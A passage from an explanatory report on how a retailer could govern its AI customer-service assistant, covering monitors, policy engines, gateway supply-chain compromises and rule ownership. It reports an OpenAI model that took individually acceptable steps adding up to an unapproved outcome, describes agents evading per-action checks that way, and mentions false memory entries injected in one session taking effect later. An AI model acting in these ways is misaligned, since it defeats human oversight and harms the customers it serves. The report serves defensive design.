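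A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can use all of these methods. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes inside vLLM, a common program for serving models. A probe can stop a response before the next token, or run in the background without adding delay. The retailer would have to train the probes and operate the model itself, which is not worth the effort when its most serious rules depend on payment and login records.

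### OpenAI's long-running model

A provider can improve the model and the checks around it together. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took steps that were each acceptable but together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed the problem, and the company paused access.

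OpenAI had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained a model for this skill, and that model stayed aligned for longer. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. Their first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been reducing needless interruptions.

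OpenAI gives no counts, it judged the severity itself, and a replayed run does not always go the same way as the original. The account also does not show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from monitoring. The account is still useful evidence against relying on either alone, because OpenAI had more control over this model than any API customer could have and still added the monitor.

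The account is also relevant to a weakness that Kaptein and colleagues acknowledged four months earlier. They warned that an agent might take steps that each score as low-risk but together reach a forbidden result, although they thought current agents were unlikely to do this deliberately. One remedy they suggest is to simulate the agent's probable next steps before allowing the current one. That would reintroduce a model's unpredictability into a check that is supposed to give the same verdict every time.

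The retailer's assistant has only two tools and about 40 turns, so it has far fewer chances to go wrong. The retailer can still adopt OpenAI's practice of turning real failures into tests. Staff can save each bad conversation they find and replay it before each change to the model, the prompt or the rules goes live.

### What the layer costs

A governance layer is one more system that can break. Kaptein and colleagues call the policy engine a single point of failure and recommend backup copies and health monitoring. LiteLLM's incident reports show how an outage can spread even when no model misbehaves. In April 2026, when a customer's database briefly stopped responding, the gateway could freeze for 30 to 120 seconds while trying to reconnect. Automatic health checks then shut it down because it appeared to have failed. In September, another customer's gateways ran out of memory when a model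 provider kept failing while a supporting database was also unreachable.

The layer's logs can leak secrets. LiteLLM reports that some custom guardrails caused it to write API keys in plain text to logs and monitoring data until a fix in March 2026. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping two sets of records. Auditors would have broad access to the decisions and rule versions, but only people investigating an incident could read the messages themselves.

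An attack can also persist in saved state. Ding and colleagues point out that a false entry written in one session may take effect much later, when filtering the current prompt no longer helps. If the retailer stores customers' preferences, it should record which message each one came from, so that staff can find and delete everything saved during a suspicious session.

#### Two compromised gateways in one year

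A gateway attracts attackers because it holds the keys to every model provider a company uses. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's official release system published a version that stole users' credentials. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the cause to a master key that the company behind LiteLLM had accidentally made public in May. Staff noticed and removed the file containing the key, but never revoked the key itself. In October an attacker used it to take control of the company's code repositories.

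LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to release more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen more than one engineer's access. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have switched the rule off anyway.

The company removed the Python package after less than two hours and the last container images about an hour later. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that users had downloaded the package about 49,000 times by then. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. No affected organisation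 has publicly confirmed a breach.

This was LiteLLM's second compromise of 2026. In March, malicious versions stayed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, for 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. The usual rate is around 1,700 a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations were fetching the newest version automatically.

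PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of each package, and a waiting period of a few days before installing anything new. A three-day wait would have avoided both malicious packages. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, so the retailer needs a way to let those through. The retailer should keep its payment credentials on a different machine from the gateway, because otherwise one bad package could expose both.

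#### Rules that block too much, and rules that reassure too much

Somebody has to own each rule, respond when the layer fails and answer approval requests. Under pressure, these people may relax a control, as LiteLLM did. For example, if the approval queue grows in December, a manager may raise the refund limit for a week and forget to lower it. Any such change should require the policy owner's consent and expire on a set date.

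New rules also block legitimate work in ways that are hard to predict. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running each one in a flag-only mode first, so the layer records what it would have stopped but lets everything continue. The retailer can read those cases before it enforces the rule. It should enforce the refund limit from the start, because waiting would cost money.

A high blocking rate can then create false confidence. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that even when enforcement stopped up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. Blocking can sometimes help agents complete tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which a check raised the success rate by stopping an action that would have silently corrupted the records and made the task impossible to finish. The retailer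 can tell which of these is happening by counting its own completed tasks.

### Who should enforce each rule

The retailer can now divide its five rules. As before, code checks facts held in company systems, and a judge handles questions of meaning. The retailer can rely on the model's training for a rule when wording varies widely and an occasional mistake does little harm. A person should decide exceptions.

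| Rule | Main responsibility | Reason | Supporting role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity before showing account data | Code | The login system has the answer, and a mistake exposes an account | Staff help customers who can't pass the check |
| Never show one customer's data to another | Code | If every lookup uses the confirmed customer's number, the model never receives anyone else's records | Training, for details that customers type in themselves |
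| Get approval for refunds above 200 euros in total | Code holds the refund and a person decides | Adding up refunds is exact, but a fair exception takes judgement | The model explains the wait |
| Say that it is an AI when asked | Model training | Customers can ask in countless ways, and the model already has the context | Code displays a permanent label, and a judge looks for denials |
| Answer or hand over every complaint | A judge recognises complaints and answers, and code keeps the deadline | Spotting a complaint takes understanding, but counting ten turns doesn't | A person takes the complaints that the assistant can't resolve |

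A better model would not change the first three assignments. It would attempt fewer forbidden actions but still lack the payment and login records needed to determine whether an action is allowed. It might make the complaint judge more accurate, or let the retailer check for denials less often.

The retailer should leave only the AI disclosure rule mainly to training. In *The Assistant Axis*, models told to act as a lawyer or a researcher typically took on the role but still identified themselves as AI. The retailer would be working against that tendency if it gave the assistant a human name and a life story. The label on the screen limits the damage if the model fails to disclose that it is an AI.

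Everything without a rule is also left to the model, including its tone, its advice about a sparking kettle and how fairly it describes store credit. If the same problem keeps appearing in the monthly transcript readings, and staff can describe it precisely enough to test, the retailer can write a sixth rule.
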